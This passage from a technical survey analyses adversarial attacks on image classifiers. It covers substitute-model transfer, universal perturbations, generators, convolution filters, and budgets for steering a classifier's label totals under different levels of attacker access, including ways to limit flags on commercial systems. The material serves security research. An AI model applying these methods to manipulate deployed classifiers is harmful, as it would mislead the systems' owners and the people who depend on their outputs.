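They first matched the substitute's classes to the real classifier's by passing clean pictures from each substitute class through the real classifier and recording its labels. If it labelled many of the lizards as snakes, the attacker could target "lizard" on the substitute to get "snake" from the real classifier. This step needs a few queries with unaltered pictures and only the top label. Most matches were intuitive enough to guess, and they barely changed with the real classifier's architecture, so an attacker might manage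 without any queries.

Inkawhich and colleagues grouped 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broad ones and gave 15 to the substitutes and 15 to the real classifiers. In test 1, the two sets of classes covered related concepts, such as different breeds of dog. In test 2, they overlapped less. The attacks used ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 together as substitutes, with a limit of 16/255. The table gives average success rates, in percent, on ResNet-34, ResNet-152, DenseNet-169, VGG-19, MobileNet-v2 and ResNeXt-50.

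| Test | Class wanted | Stand-in on the substitute | Features: any wrong label | Features: chosen label | Final output: chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terrier or retriever | Spaniel | 75.4 | 69.2 | 13.8 |
| 1 | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 75.8 | 65.3 | 6.2 |
| 1 | Snake | Lizard | 69.8 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| 1 | Beetle | Insect | 68.0 | 32.0 | 8.1 |
| 1 | Crab | Fish | 61.3 | 25.0 | 5.8 |
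| 1 | Large vehicle | Boat | 59.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | Large vehicle | Train | 60.8 | 44.8 | 8.1 |
| 2 | Spider | Insect | 55.7 | 44.4 | 7.0 |
| 2 | House cat | Spaniel | 59.7 | 22.5 | 5.1 |
| 2 | Fungus | Fruit | 51.7 | 5.6 | 2.2 |

Matching features worked far better than attacking the substitute's final output. But the output attack used cross-entropy and ran for only ten steps, so a longer attack on raw scores might narrow the gap.

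A strong correspondence between two classes doesn't guarantee that the attack will produce the intended label. With "boat" as the stand-in for "large vehicle", the real classifier mislabeled about 60% of the pictures but labeled only 2% as "large vehicle". The other 58% went to classes the attacker hadn't chosen, which would distort the class mix without bringing it closer to the target. The pairs in test 1 also cover only nine of the real classifier's fifteen classes. They include no stand-in for "computer" or "train", so an attacker who wanted to inflate either count might have no way to do it.

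The landing rate also depended heavily on the class of the original picture. For the pair "snake" and "lizard", it ranged from 32% for pictures of clothing to 84% for pictures of monkeys, and the best starting class differed for other pairs. An attacker planning a transition matrix therefore needs a separate landing rate for each combination of source and target, not one average per target.

The approach also worked on larger sets of classes. Inkawhich and colleagues used ImageNet substitutes to attack classifiers for Places365, which sorts scenes into 365 types. Nine of the twenty class pairs tested had landing rates above 30%. Targeting "mountain tent" on the substitute produced "campsite" 59.5% of the time, while targeting "geyser" produced "hot spring" only 6.6% of the time.

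### When the attacker knows only part of the system

A substitute can differ from the real classifier in other ways as well. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials form the name FAIL:

- Features: which parts of the input the attacker knows the classifier uses.
- Algorithm: how much the attacker knows about the model and its training method.
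- Instances: which training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

For example, a malware detector might have a publicly known architecture but use private training data and undisclosed reputation scores. Even an attacker who knows about such a score may be unable to change it.

Suciu and colleagues tested JSMA, an older targeted attack that changes a few pixels at a time, on handwritten digits. They limited one dimension at a time and made 100 attempts under each condition.

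| Attacker's limitation | Success on the attacker's model | Success on the real classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Knows only the central 62% of each image | 86% | 7% |
| Knows only the central 32% | 67% | 3% |
| Substitute has one hidden layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Substitute has half the neurons in its fully connected layers | 82% | 20% |
| Has 70% of the training data | 93% | 18% |
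| Can change only the central 41% of each image | 80% | 34% |
| Can change only the central 18% | 80% | 4% |

(The paper's text gives 32% and 62% as the shares of each image hidden from the attacker, but the crop sizes it states match the shares left visible.)

Success on the substitute did not predict success on the real classifier. The attacker with the shallower network would have expected 99 successes based on the substitute but got 10 on the real classifier. Hidden features reduced transfer more than a different architecture or missing data did, and Suciu and colleagues consider keeping features secret the most promising way to hinder attackers.

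The exact rates probably don't apply to current attacks, which reach a much larger margin on the substitute. Suciu and colleagues also cite earlier work where transfer stayed above 80% with limited data, because the attacker had chosen additional training examples that made the substitute a closer copy. The general problem remains for any attacker without feedback, who can't measure how close the copy is.

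### What this does to the class mix

Suppose the clean mix is 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, and the attacker aims every input from A at C. The plan predicts 0% A, 30% B and 70% C. On the real classifier, 40% of these inputs land in C, 45% stay in A and 15% fall in B. The resulting mix is

- A: 0.5 × 0.45 = 22.5%
- B: 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 37.5%
- C: 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 40%

The attack has moved the mix in the intended direction, but C is 30 points short and B has grown although the plan left it alone. For a full transition matrix, the share of class j in the output is

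the sum, over all source classes i and aims a, of pᵢ × tᵢₐ × ℓᵢₐⱼ

where ℓᵢₐⱼ is the fraction of inputs from class i, aimed at class a, that the real classifier labels j.

An attacker who knew these fractions could plan around them. To raise C to 35%, for example, the attacker would need to move 15% of all inputs there, which at a landing rate of 40% means aiming 75% of class A at C. But the attacker can only guess the landing rate. Because A makes up half of the inputs, each 10-point error in that guess shifts C's share by 5 points when all of A is aimed at C.

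Errors in practice could be much larger than 10 points. If the attacker uses L2T on ResNet-50 without knowing what the real classifier is, the landing rate could be 41.5% if it is ViT or 93.6% if it is Visformer. C's share in the example would then be 41% or 67%, respectively.

Trial attacks on the substitute don't solve this. SU, another method Wang and colleagues tested, reached the chosen label on ResNet-50 every time but averaged only 5.4% success on the seven other classifiers. An attacker who measured reach on the substitute would conclude that every move was possible, and even planning methods that account for reach would treat the moves as certain. Removing unreachable classes and drawing again also fails, because the attacker doesn't know which attempts failed.

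The attacker can get a better estimate by keeping one model out of the attack and testing on it privately. If the attacker computes L2T on ResNet-50, a test on VGG-16 would give a landing rate of 80.5%. That is close to the rate on Swin (84.3%) but almost twice the rate on ViT. If the real classifier is ViT, C is about 20 points below the forecast.

Shrinking a class is more realistic for this attacker than producing a particular mix of labels, because any wrong label is enough. On ordinary image classifiers, all five methods in the table caused a wrong label for about 80% of images or more, on average.

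### Why more inputs don't correct the error

As the number of inputs grows, the random variation in how many are classified as C becomes small relative to the total. An error in the estimated success rate doesn't shrink in this way, because it comes from a mismatch between two fixed models. If the real classifier requires a larger change than the substitute before it outputs C, inputs from A will tend to fail to reach C, however many there are.

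Let s be the typical error in the attacker's estimate of the landing rate ℓ, and n the number of inputs from A. If the class shares are otherwise exact, the typical squared error in C's share is about

p_A² × ( s² + ℓ(1 − ℓ) ÷ n )

Only the second term contains n. With s = 0.1 and ℓ = 0.4, the typical error is 6.1 points over 100 inputs in total and 5.0 points over 10,000, and it stays at 5.0 however long the attack continues.

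Spreading the plan over many moves may not help much either, because the errors can share a cause. ViT had the lowest landing rate of the seven classifiers for every method in the table. An attacker who expected an average classifier but faced ViT would probably fall short on most moves, and the shortfalls would add up.

But a constant error is easy to correct once the attacker gets any feedback. If the owner publishes the totals, the attacker in the example can see that C's share is 40%. The attacker can then subtract the original 20% and divide the result by A's share of 50% to get the landing rate, 40%, without any test queries. This works only if the attacker knows the clean mix and it hasn't changed. Larger plans need more observations. With three classes there are six possible moves and twelve unknown fractions, but each published mix gives only two independent numbers, so the attacker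 would have to try at least six different plans to work out all the fractions.

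## One prepared change for many inputs

Computing a new change for every input takes gradient steps or queries each time. An attacker can instead prepare once and reuse the result, which can be a single fixed change (a universal perturbation), a neural network that generates a change for each input, or an image filter with fixed weights.

### Training one change over a sample

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single, very small change could make an image classifier mislabel natural images with high probability. The algorithm went through a sample of images, used DeepFool to find the extra change that would push each one across a class boundary, and added it to the shared change.

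That attack accepted any wrong label. To get a chosen label yₜ, the attacker looks for the change δ that minimises

the average of L(x + δ, yₜ) over the inputs x, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where L is the same cross-entropy loss that projected gradient descent lowers for one input. At each training step, the attacker adds δ to a batch of inputs, computes the gradient of the loss for each of them, averages the gradients and moves δ a little, within the limit ε, in the direction that lowers the average loss. Once training is over, the attack takes one addition per input and no further access to the model.

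The best possible attack on an individual input can reach any class that a universal perturbation reaches on that input at the same ε, because it could use the same change. The universal perturbation will usually reach fewer classes. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) notes that there is no natural cutoff for the fraction of inputs on which a change must work to count as universal, so the label "universal" is not very informative without a success rate on inputs outside the training sample.

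The attacker also needs a sample to train on. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports that the original algorithm fooled AlexNet, an early image classifier, on 84.3% of images after training on a larger sample, but on only 48.7% after training on 500 images. The rate for the paper's own method fell only from 97.2% to 96.1%. These rates count any wrong label as a success, but they suggest that an attacker with a good method doesn't need much data.

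### Success on new inputs

In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) trained targeted universal perturbations for seven image classifiers, with eight randomly chosen target classes for each. The table gives average results on test images, in percent. The success rate excludes images that already belong to the target class, while the last column includes them.

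| Images | Classes | Classifier | Given the chosen label | Still labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | ResNet-50 | 71.4 | 13.4 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | VGG-19 | 70.1 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | GoogLeNet | 58.4 | 19.5 |
| Sign-language letters | 29 | MobileNet | 99.7 | 3.5 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 101 | ShuffleNetV2 | 84.2 | 5.9 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 23.6 |
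| CIFAR-10 | 10 | WideResNet | 93.3 | 15.4 |

In the sign-language case, 3.5% of images kept their correct label, which is almost exactly the share that already belonged to the target class. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, about 15% of images ended up with a wrong label that the attacker hadn't chosen, although this classifier already mislabels about 27% of unaltered images.

The success rate depends heavily on the distortion limit and also on the training algorithm. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the rate was 27.4% at ε = 5/255, 71.4% at 10/255 and 91.3% at 15/255. On GoogLeNet, a method based on projected gradient descent reached only 28.1%, while a newer one called SGA reached 64.0%.

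In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained targeted universal perturbations on CLIP, a public model that matches images to text descriptions, without any access to the classifiers they attacked. The training images came from other datasets. With a large perturbation limit of 32/255, the average success rate across CIFAR-10 classifiers ranged from 90.1% for the target "dog" to 98.5% for "truck". On ImageNet, with "hen" as the target, it ranged from 40.8% for Swin Transformers to 85.1% for MobileNets.

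Xu, Dai and colleagues asked ten volunteers and found that people can mostly see a change of 32/255. Lowering the limit to 16/255 reduced the CIFAR-10 success rate from 96.3% to 71.1%. That rate covers all test images, including the tenth that already belong to the target class. If those images kept their label, the change moved about 68% of the others into the target class.

### Networks that generate the change

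A generator is a neural network G that produces a change G(x) for each input x. The attacker trains it with the same loss as before, but replaces the fixed δ with G(x) and uses the gradient to update the network's weights. Because the change can depend on the input, a generator should in principle do at least as well as a single fixed change.

Attackers can also use a generator to produce a universal perturbation, but this had no obvious advantage over optimising the perturbation directly. Across six of the classifiers that Sun and colleagues attacked, the generator-based method GAP averaged 63.2%, compared with 79.0% for SGA, which uses direct optimisation.

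One generator can also serve many target classes, which is more useful for steering. C-GNC takes a text description of the target class as a second input. When Xu, Dai and colleagues trained it on ResNet-50 and fine-tuned it for the target "hen", it succeeded on an average of 66.9% of images across the ImageNet classifiers, close to the 69.7% for their own universal perturbation. The generator in *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) takes a picture of the target class instead. The paper shows examples at ε = 16/255 where the attack produced classes that were absent from the generator's training. If this works reliably, an attacker could add a new target class without further preparation.

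### A filter with a few dozen weights

Generators can be large. Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, cite an earlier design that needed between 3.4 and 233.7 million parameters, and they replace it with an ordinary image filter. A 3×3 filter computes a weighted sum of each pixel and its eight neighbours, so it needs only nine weights per colour channel. The attack adds the filtered image to the original:

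x′ = x + x ∗ k

where k is the filter and ∗ stands for convolution, the operation of applying the filter at every position. Training raises the classifier's loss on its original labels, with a penalty on large weights to keep the change small.

The researchers trained the filters for 25 passes over 100 to 3,000 images and tested them on 5,000 others. A filter trained on only 100 images fooled the VGG-13 classifier on 56% of test images, compared with 27% for a standard edge-detection filter. The paper's abstract gives success rates of 30% to 80% for 3×3 filters across classifiers, but its introduction gives 45% to 94%, so the exact range is unclear.

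This attack needs little computation, but its distortion is fairly large. The main experiments fix the peak signal-to-noise ratio at 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 25 levels out of 255. By comparison, a universal perturbation with ε = 10/255 can't change any value by more than 10 levels.

Warnecke and Rieck also recorded which wrong labels ResNet-50 gave when they attacked it with a 5×5 filter. At 20 decibels, 20.1% of the successful attacks ended in "swing" and 10.4% in "mountain bike". With a weaker filter, at 30 decibels, 39.1% ended in "window screen" and no other class got more than 1.6%. An even spread over 1,000 classes would give each 0.1%. The two strengths had none of their five most common classes in common, so the attacker can't easily predict which wrong labels the model will give before testing the filter.

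The less common labels at 30 decibels included "spider web", "harp" and "shopping basket". Like window screens, these have fine repeated lines, so the weaker filter probably adds a texture that the classifier associates with them. Fixed perturbations seem to work in a similar way. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes an analysis in which the universal perturbation influenced the prediction more than the image did, which wasn't true of changes made for one image. Sun and colleagues measured how evenly activity was spread across the neurons in each layer. In the deeper layers, the values for altered images moved towards the value for the perturbation alone. The classifier may mostly give the same label because it is mostly responding to the same added pattern.

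The filter tests were all untargeted. The paper gives a formula for training a filter towards a chosen class but reports no results for it, and nine weights per channel may be too few to imitate most classes.

### One change with a different target for each input

A universal perturbation doesn't have to send every input to the same class. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, trained a single change P to give each of n images its own target class, by minimising

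( L(x₁ + P, y₁) + … + L(xₙ + P, yₙ) ) ÷ n

where y₁ to yₙ are the targets, chosen at random from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The classifier was ResNet-50, and the images came from CIFAR-10, enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels. With batches of up to about 160 images, all of them reached their targets within 200 steps. Larger batches produced more successes in total but left some images behind, probably the harder ones.

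In a run with 1,024 images, even at the highest resolution, the maximum change to a pixel was well above 8/255, a common limit in this research. At lower resolutions, the changes were larger and fewer images reached their targets.

Fort explains the result with a simple model. Suppose an image is surrounded by N regions where the classifier is confident of some class, and a change that lands in one of them has a 1/C chance of producing the class the attacker wants, where C is the number of classes. The chance that one change works for n images at once is (1/C)ⁿ, so the attacker can expect to find a suitable change only if N is at least Cⁿ. For 160 images and 1,000 classes, this gives 10⁴⁸⁰ regions. The model is crude, but it shows how many options the attacker has when searching for a change that suits a particular set of images.

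The same model implies that the change won't work on new images. The search picked P because it happened to suit those 160 images, and the chance that P leads to the assigned class for the next image is still only 1 in 1,000. The paper doesn't test this, but a much better result would be surprising, because the targets were random and there was no pattern connecting images to targets for P to capture.

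A multi-attack doesn't save computation either. Training on 160 images for 200 steps takes 32,000 gradients, or 200 per image, compared with at most 30 per input for the projected gradient descent attack in the speech experiments. A multi-attack could still suit an attacker who knows the exact inputs in advance and can apply only one change to all of them. That attacker could produce almost any class mix on that set, without the random variation of drawing targets.

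### Making the change depend on the source class

A change is more likely to work on new inputs if the target depends on the input's class. *Label Universal Targeted Attack* (2019) trains a change to send inputs from one class to a chosen label while suppressing that label for other inputs. *CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) trains a change to fool the classifier only on a chosen group of classes.

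Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also chose both the source and the target class in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. Half of each training batch came from the source class, and the loss for those images fell as the target's score rose, until the target led the other classes by a fixed margin. The other half came from the remaining classes, and the loss for those images was lower when the change left the original label in place. The two aims conflict, because a change that makes one class look like the target tends to do the same to the others.

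The tests covered ten source-target pairs on ImageNet validation images, with the change limited to 15/255. On two of the classifiers, the change moved an average of 73% of source-class images to the target class, but it also moved some images from other classes, about 14% on one classifier and 17% on the other.

This spillover could distort the class mix more than the intended move does. If a classifier has ten equally common classes, and the change moves 73% of the source class and 15% of the other eight classes to the target, the source class adds 7.3 percentage points to the target's share and the other eight together add 12. The change affects the source class much more strongly, but most of the inputs it moves come from other classes.

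### Producing a target mix with prepared changes

An attacker who only wants to increase one class's share of the outputs needs one targeted universal perturbation, and can control that share by adding the perturbation to more or fewer inputs. Increasing the shares of several classes generally requires a separate perturbation for each class and a plan for which inputs receive which one.

Suppose the attacker has a change for every class. Each one works on a fraction s of the inputs from other classes and leaves the rest with their original label. Inputs that already belong to the target class stay there. If the attacker gives a random fraction qⱼ of all inputs the change for class j, the output share of class j is

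s × qⱼ + (1 − s) × pⱼ

where pⱼ is its clean share, as before. The attacker can set this equal to the target share and solve for qⱼ. In the three-class example, where the clean mix is 50% A, 30% B and 20% C and the target mix is 20%, 30% and 50%, a success rate of 70% means using the change for A on 7.1% of the inputs, the one for B on 30% and the one for C on 62.9%.

With this plan, the attacker doesn't need to know any input's class or check whether a change worked. But some inputs get the change that targets the class they already belong to, so the fooling rate is about 52%. If the attacker can tell the classes apart and avoids this, the fooling rate rises to 70% with the same class mix. Under either version, a class's share can't fall below (1 − s)pⱼ, which is 15% for A.

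Real changes won't follow the formula exactly, because success varies by class and some failures produce a third label. An attacker with the weights can measure these differences using only one forward pass per trial. The 66,000 planning trials of Vadillo and colleagues would take 66,000 forward passes instead of up to 1.98 million DeepFool steps. The attacker could also try the prepared changes for all 11 wrong classes on every new input and then follow a transition matrix as usual. Prepared changes work on fewer inputs, though, because an attack computed for a single input might succeed where they all fail.

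For future work, Vadillo and colleagues suggest training a single universal perturbation, or a generator, to produce the target mix by itself. The training would have to reward the right totals over a batch instead of a particular label for each input. This would be difficult with a fixed change, which tends to push many inputs to the same label. The spillover that Benz and colleagues measured also suggests that it is hard to move even one selected group of inputs without affecting others. A generator seems more promising because it can add a different pattern to each input.

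### When preparation pays for itself

If preparing one change costs P gradient steps, the attacker needs m changes, and the alternative costs a steps per input, the two approaches cost the same after

m × P ÷ a

inputs. This ignores the cost of adding the change, which is tiny. As an illustration, suppose preparation costs 100,000 steps and the alternative costs 30 per input. One prepared change pays for itself after about 3,334 inputs, and a set of changes for 12 target classes after 40,000.

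The next table adds estimates based on published training settings. One step is one gradient for one input, and the alternative is still set at 30 steps.

| Preparation | Steps | Break-even number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative, one target class | 100,000 | 3,334 |
| Illustrative, 12 target classes | 1,200,000 | 40,000 |
| Xu, Dai and colleagues, one target class | 320,000 | 10,667 |
| The same method, 12 target classes | 3,840,000 | 128,000 |
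| Warnecke and Rieck, 100 training images, any wrong label | 2,500 | 84 |
| Warnecke and Rieck, 3,000 training images, any wrong label | 75,000 | 2,500 |

All these figures are rough, because a step through a large model such as CLIP takes far more computation than a step through a small speech classifier. They also depend heavily on which attack the prepared changes replace. If the attacker would otherwise try all 11 wrong classes on each input, at up to 330 steps, the illustrative set of 12 changes starts to save computation after about 3,640 inputs instead of 40,000. If the alternative is a single-step attack, the set saves computation only after 1.2 million inputs. A generator that covers every class needs only one round of training, though probably a longer one.

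The preparation time is manageable in absolute terms. Sun and colleagues report that training one universal perturbation with a public version of the original algorithm takes more than 40 minutes. If a targeted perturbation takes about as long, training 12 would take a little over eight hours on similar hardware. On a live stream, preparation may be worthwhile even if the stream ends before the break-even point.

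Access to inputs may limit an attacker more than computation does. To move 1,500 inputs out of a class, an attacker whose changes work 70% of the time has to alter about 2,140 inputs, compared with about 1,580 at a 95% success rate. Each altered input also carries one of a few fixed patterns, which a defender may be able to find and filter out.

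## Comparing attacks by cost and by error

Two attackers can miss the same target mix of outputs by the same amount for different reasons. Only some errors shrink as the number of inputs grows, so anyone judging how precisely an attacker could steer a classifier has to estimate those separately from the rest.

### Where the error comes from

An attacker who draws each target at random will get a slightly uneven result by chance. If a class has a target share of p, and the outputs for n inputs are independent, its actual share typically differs from p by

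√( p(1 − p) ÷ n )

The last column of the table shows the same effect on a whole mix of twelve equal shares. It gives the fraction of outputs that would have to change class to match that mix.

| Inputs | Typical error for a class with a 20% share | Outputs in the wrong place, twelve equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 1% |

An attacker who sees the results can remove most of this error by filling a quota for each class. Without feedback, the attacker controls only how many inputs to aim at each class, and chance still affects how many of those attempts succeed.

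Measuring reach on too few inputs causes a different error. If the true reach from one class to another is 30%, an estimate from 500 inputs is typically off by 2 percentage points, one from 50 inputs by 6.5 points and one from 10 inputs by 14.5 points. These errors affect the class mix less. When each class supplies a twelfth of the inputs, a 6.5-point error in one reach figure changes the target class's share by only about half a point, and errors from different source classes partly cancel.

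This fits what Vadillo and colleagues found when they reduced the number of recordings used for planning. Using DeepFool at ε = 0.01, they tried 500, 100, 50, 10 and 1 recordings per class. Accuracy stayed high with 50 or more per class and fell with 10 or fewer.

EWTM, the method that reweights the measured reach, was the most sensitive to small samples. It found a valid plan every time with 50 or more recordings per class, in 84.6% of cases with 10, and in 0.8% with one. At this ε, about 37% of recordings can't be moved to any wrong class. If the only recording from a class is one of these, EWTM treats the class as immovable, which rules out any target that gives the class less than its clean share of 8.3%. A rough calculation suggests that, with one recording per class, this alone would keep the success rate below about 4%. Vadillo and colleagues warn that small samples could reduce success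 more where reach is less regular than in their speech task.

More trials or a longer attack will not correct a bias that many inputs share. Examples are a wrong guess about how often a transfer attack lands and the rescaling step in the published planning methods. Errors in the speech experiments were up to ten times what chance would produce, and bias was probably the main cause.

The inputs or the model can also change after the attacker makes the plan. The three-class matrix used earlier turns a clean mix of 50% A, 30% B and 20% C into 20% A, 30% B and 50% C. If the clean mix drifts to 40% A, 30% B and 30% C, the same matrix produces 25% A, 31% B and 44% C. The attacker can correct this by replanning, but only after noticing the drift.

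Once the owner retrains the classifier, an attacker with the old weights has only a substitute for the current model. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that attacks on these systems are especially impractical when the model keeps changing. The effect may be weaker if the owner retrains occasionally on mostly the same data, because the old version would still be a close substitute.

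### A budget for 10,000 inputs

Published comparisons of attacks are often unfair because, as Cinà and colleagues point out, researchers tend to show a new attack beating older ones with different settings and different numbers of passes through the model. The next table uses the same task throughout, with 10,000 inputs and twelve classes. Trying all eleven wrong classes on every input takes 110,000 attempts. The other columns show the number of attempts when the attacker draws one target first and tries another class only after a failure, assuming each class is independently reachable for 90% or 30% of inputs.

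| Attack | Trying all 11 classes | Drawing first, 90% reach | Drawing first, 30% reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 110,000 gradients | 11,100 | 32,700 |
| 30 steps | 3.3 million gradients | 333,000 | 980,000 |
| 1,000 steps | 110 million gradients | 11.1 million | 32.7 million |
| 10,000 queries per attempt (illustrative) | 1.1 billion queries | 111 million | 327 million |

These are upper limits for the iterative attacks, which can stop early when they succeed. A stronger attack also fails less often, which offsets part of its extra computation. If a one-step attack has 30% reach and a 30-step attack has 90%, the stronger one needs about ten times as much computation per success, rather than thirty.

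Gradients and queries aren't interchangeable, because the attacker computes gradients in private but sends queries to a machine someone else controls. At 1,000 gradients a second, 3.3 million take 55 minutes and 110 million take about 31 hours. At 100 queries a second, 1.1 billion take more than four months, and at a tenth of a cent each they cost $1.1 million. Drawing first with 90% reach reduces the time to about 13 days and the cost to about $111,000. All these rates are illustrative.

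Planning can take more attempts than the attack it is meant to guide. With 90% reach, drawing first needs about 11,100 attempts for all 10,000 inputs, while trials on 500 inputs per class need 66,000 and trials on 50 per class need 6,600. If the attack works on most inputs and the attacker can count the results, even the smaller trials may be unnecessary, since a simple plan with quotas would do.

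These totals leave out the attacker's own time. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reviews 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. The paper also quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that building a tool to produce varied attacks with no obvious feature in common takes more resources than the optimisation. Someone steering a class mix would need such a tool, because the attack has to work on hundreds or thousands of inputs.

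### Four attackers with the same goal

Suppose the twelve classes are equally common and an attacker wants to raise one of them from 8.3% to 20% of the outputs. The attacker must change at least 1,167 labels over 10,000 inputs. The table gives rough figures for four kinds of attacker, assuming that each can alter any of the inputs. The figures for attackers without the weights come from tests on image classifiers with no special defences, so they show the scale of the resources needed and shouldn't be read as forecasts.

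| Attacker | Likely attack | Cost | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the weights | 30-step gradient descent | up to 39,000 gradients | 20% |
| Sees scores | Transfer attack, then a score-based search | 0.4 to 17 million queries | 20% |
| Sees labels and pays for flags | One transfer attack per input | up to 670 to 8,900 flags | 11.5% to 20% |
| Sees nothing | Transfer attack | about 450,000 gradient steps | 14.6% to 22.4% |

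**An attacker with an open-weight or stolen model** has little reason to use anything more elaborate than 30-step gradient descent. At 90% reach, the attacker has to alter about 1,300 inputs, which takes less than a minute at 1,000 gradients a second. The attacker can check every label in private and fill the quota exactly. Single-step attacks save very little time, and 1,000-step attacks are worth trying only on inputs where 30 steps fail. If inputs arrive too fast for 30 steps each, the attacker can prepare universal perturbations in advance.

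This attacker can realistically aim for any class mix within the attack's reach, including a normal-looking mix in which most labels are wrong. But the copy has to match the deployed model. An owner who fine-tunes an open-weight model, or processes inputs in an undisclosed way, forces the attacker to rely partly on transfer. For stolen weights, *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* raises the question of whether the attack reveals a larger security failure, such as weak passwords or a data leak. An intruder who can copy the model may also be able to edit the stored totals, which would be far easier than altering 1,300 inputs.

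**A customer who sees scores** would probably start with a transfer attack and switch to a score-based search when it fails. The hybrid attack of Suya and colleagues needed about 340 queries per success on CIFAR-10 and 14,430 on ImageNet. At those rates, 1,167 successes would take roughly 400,000 queries or 17 million, and making all 10,000 labels wrong would take 3.4 million or 144 million. The actual number could be much lower, because Suya and colleagues always targeted the least likely class and this customer can choose the easiest inputs.

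Because the customer sees every result, the final error can be close to zero, as long as the test queries don't count towards the totals. But customers usually control only the inputs they send. On a marketplace that sorts photographs of goods by condition, a seller might alter their own photographs but couldn't change how the classifier labels other sellers'. Realistically, a customer can aim to shift the totals for one or two classes within their own batch.

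**A user who sees only labels and is penalised for flagged inputs** needs to limit flags more than queries. In the worst case, where every class except the target is flagged, attacking 1,167 inputs would draw about 120,000 flags even with the most efficient search that Debenedetti and colleagues tested. A single transfer attack draws at most one flag per input. If 63.6% of attempts work, as in the CIFAR-10 tests by Suya and colleagues, the user reaches the target share with no more than 670 flags. At their ImageNet rate of 3.4%, the user could move only about 310 inputs to the target class and would draw up to 8,900 flags.

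A user who searches anyway can reduce the cost by making fewer queries on the flagged side of the class boundary. *Rewriting the Budget* splits the search interval unevenly instead of in half. If a flagged query costs c times as much as an unflagged one, the search tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the unflagged end, or a quarter of the way when c = 3. The search also tests more random directions on the unflagged side and gives the rarer flagged results more weight.

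The benefit of the two changes depends on c. With a total budget of 10,000 and c = 2, they reduced HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 distance on an ImageNet classifier only from 2.24 to 2.13. With a budget of 250,000 and c = 1,000, the distance fell from 23.7 to 12.3, which is still large because the budget allows fewer than 250 flagged queries. These attacks were untargeted, so forcing a chosen label would require a larger distance or a larger budget.

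The value of c is hard to estimate. *Rewriting the Budget* gives an example in which an account survives about ten flags and can make 2,400 submissions a day. If the attacker needs a new account after reaching either limit, a flag costs about 240 times as much as an ordinary submission. This is well below the range of 1,000 to 10,000 that Debenedetti and colleagues consider possible. An attacker willing to wait until the next day would pay less for ordinary submissions, which would raise the ratio.

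Commercial classifiers are probably harder to attack than results on research models suggest. Debenedetti and colleagues found one commercial image classifier much harder to attack, presumably because it accepted only whole-number colour values. They add that earlier tests on commercial systems used just three to five images because of the query cost. This user can realistically change a few chosen inputs, or move inputs between classes that nobody flags. Feedback would allow an exact count, but the penalties will usually end the attack first.

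**An outsider who can submit each input only once, and never sees the label,** has to guess the landing rate. An outsider who expects 77.6%, the average for the best method that Wang and colleagues tested, would aim 1,504 inputs at the target class. At the rates they found, the class would end up at 14.6% on ViT or 22.4% on Visformer. The computation is manageable, at 300 steps per input, but more of it wouldn't identify the classifier. An outsider can therefore hope to raise or lower a class's share of the outputs, but not to set it to a chosen value.

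### When a cheap attack is enough

The reach an attacker needs depends on how far the class mix has to move. To raise a class from a share of p to p̃ while controlling every input, the attack must reach that class from at least

(p̃ − p) ÷ (1 − p)

of the other inputs. An attacker who controls a random quarter of the inputs needs four times as much. For a class that starts at 8.3%, the requirements are:

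| Target share | Reach needed with all inputs | Reach needed with a quarter of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% | 7.3% |
| 15% | 7.3% | 29% |
| 20% | 12.7% | 51% |
| 50% | 45% | impossible |

A one-step attack that works on only one input in ten is therefore enough to raise the class's share to 15% if the attacker can try all the inputs and keep the successes, and it would take fewer than 10,000 gradient computations. The same attack is useless to someone who controls a quarter of the inputs and wants 20%. Having few classes also helps the attacker. Three classes allow six moves from one class to another, while twelve allow 132, and a plan that uses many moves is more likely to depend on one that rarely works.

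Attackers need computationally intensive attacks when they can't skip inputs. This happens when nearly every label has to be wrong, a common class has to almost disappear, or specific inputs matter, such as one patient's scans. Attacks that use less computation can also fail if the distortion limit is tight or the classifier is adversarially trained. More computation eventually stops helping, though. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports diminishing returns from testing more candidate changes at each step, because the gradient already identifies the most important places to change.

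An attacker who can add inputs freely may not need adversarial examples. Submitting 1,459 genuine inputs from the class in the example would raise its share to 20%, assuming that the classifier labels them correctly. Adding inputs works much less well for shrinking a class. Halving a class that makes up 30% of 10,000 inputs would take 10,000 new inputs from other classes, whereas altering 1,500 of the existing ones would be enough. Adversarial attacks are therefore most useful to someone who wants to hide a common class or can't add inputs.

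### What real attackers do

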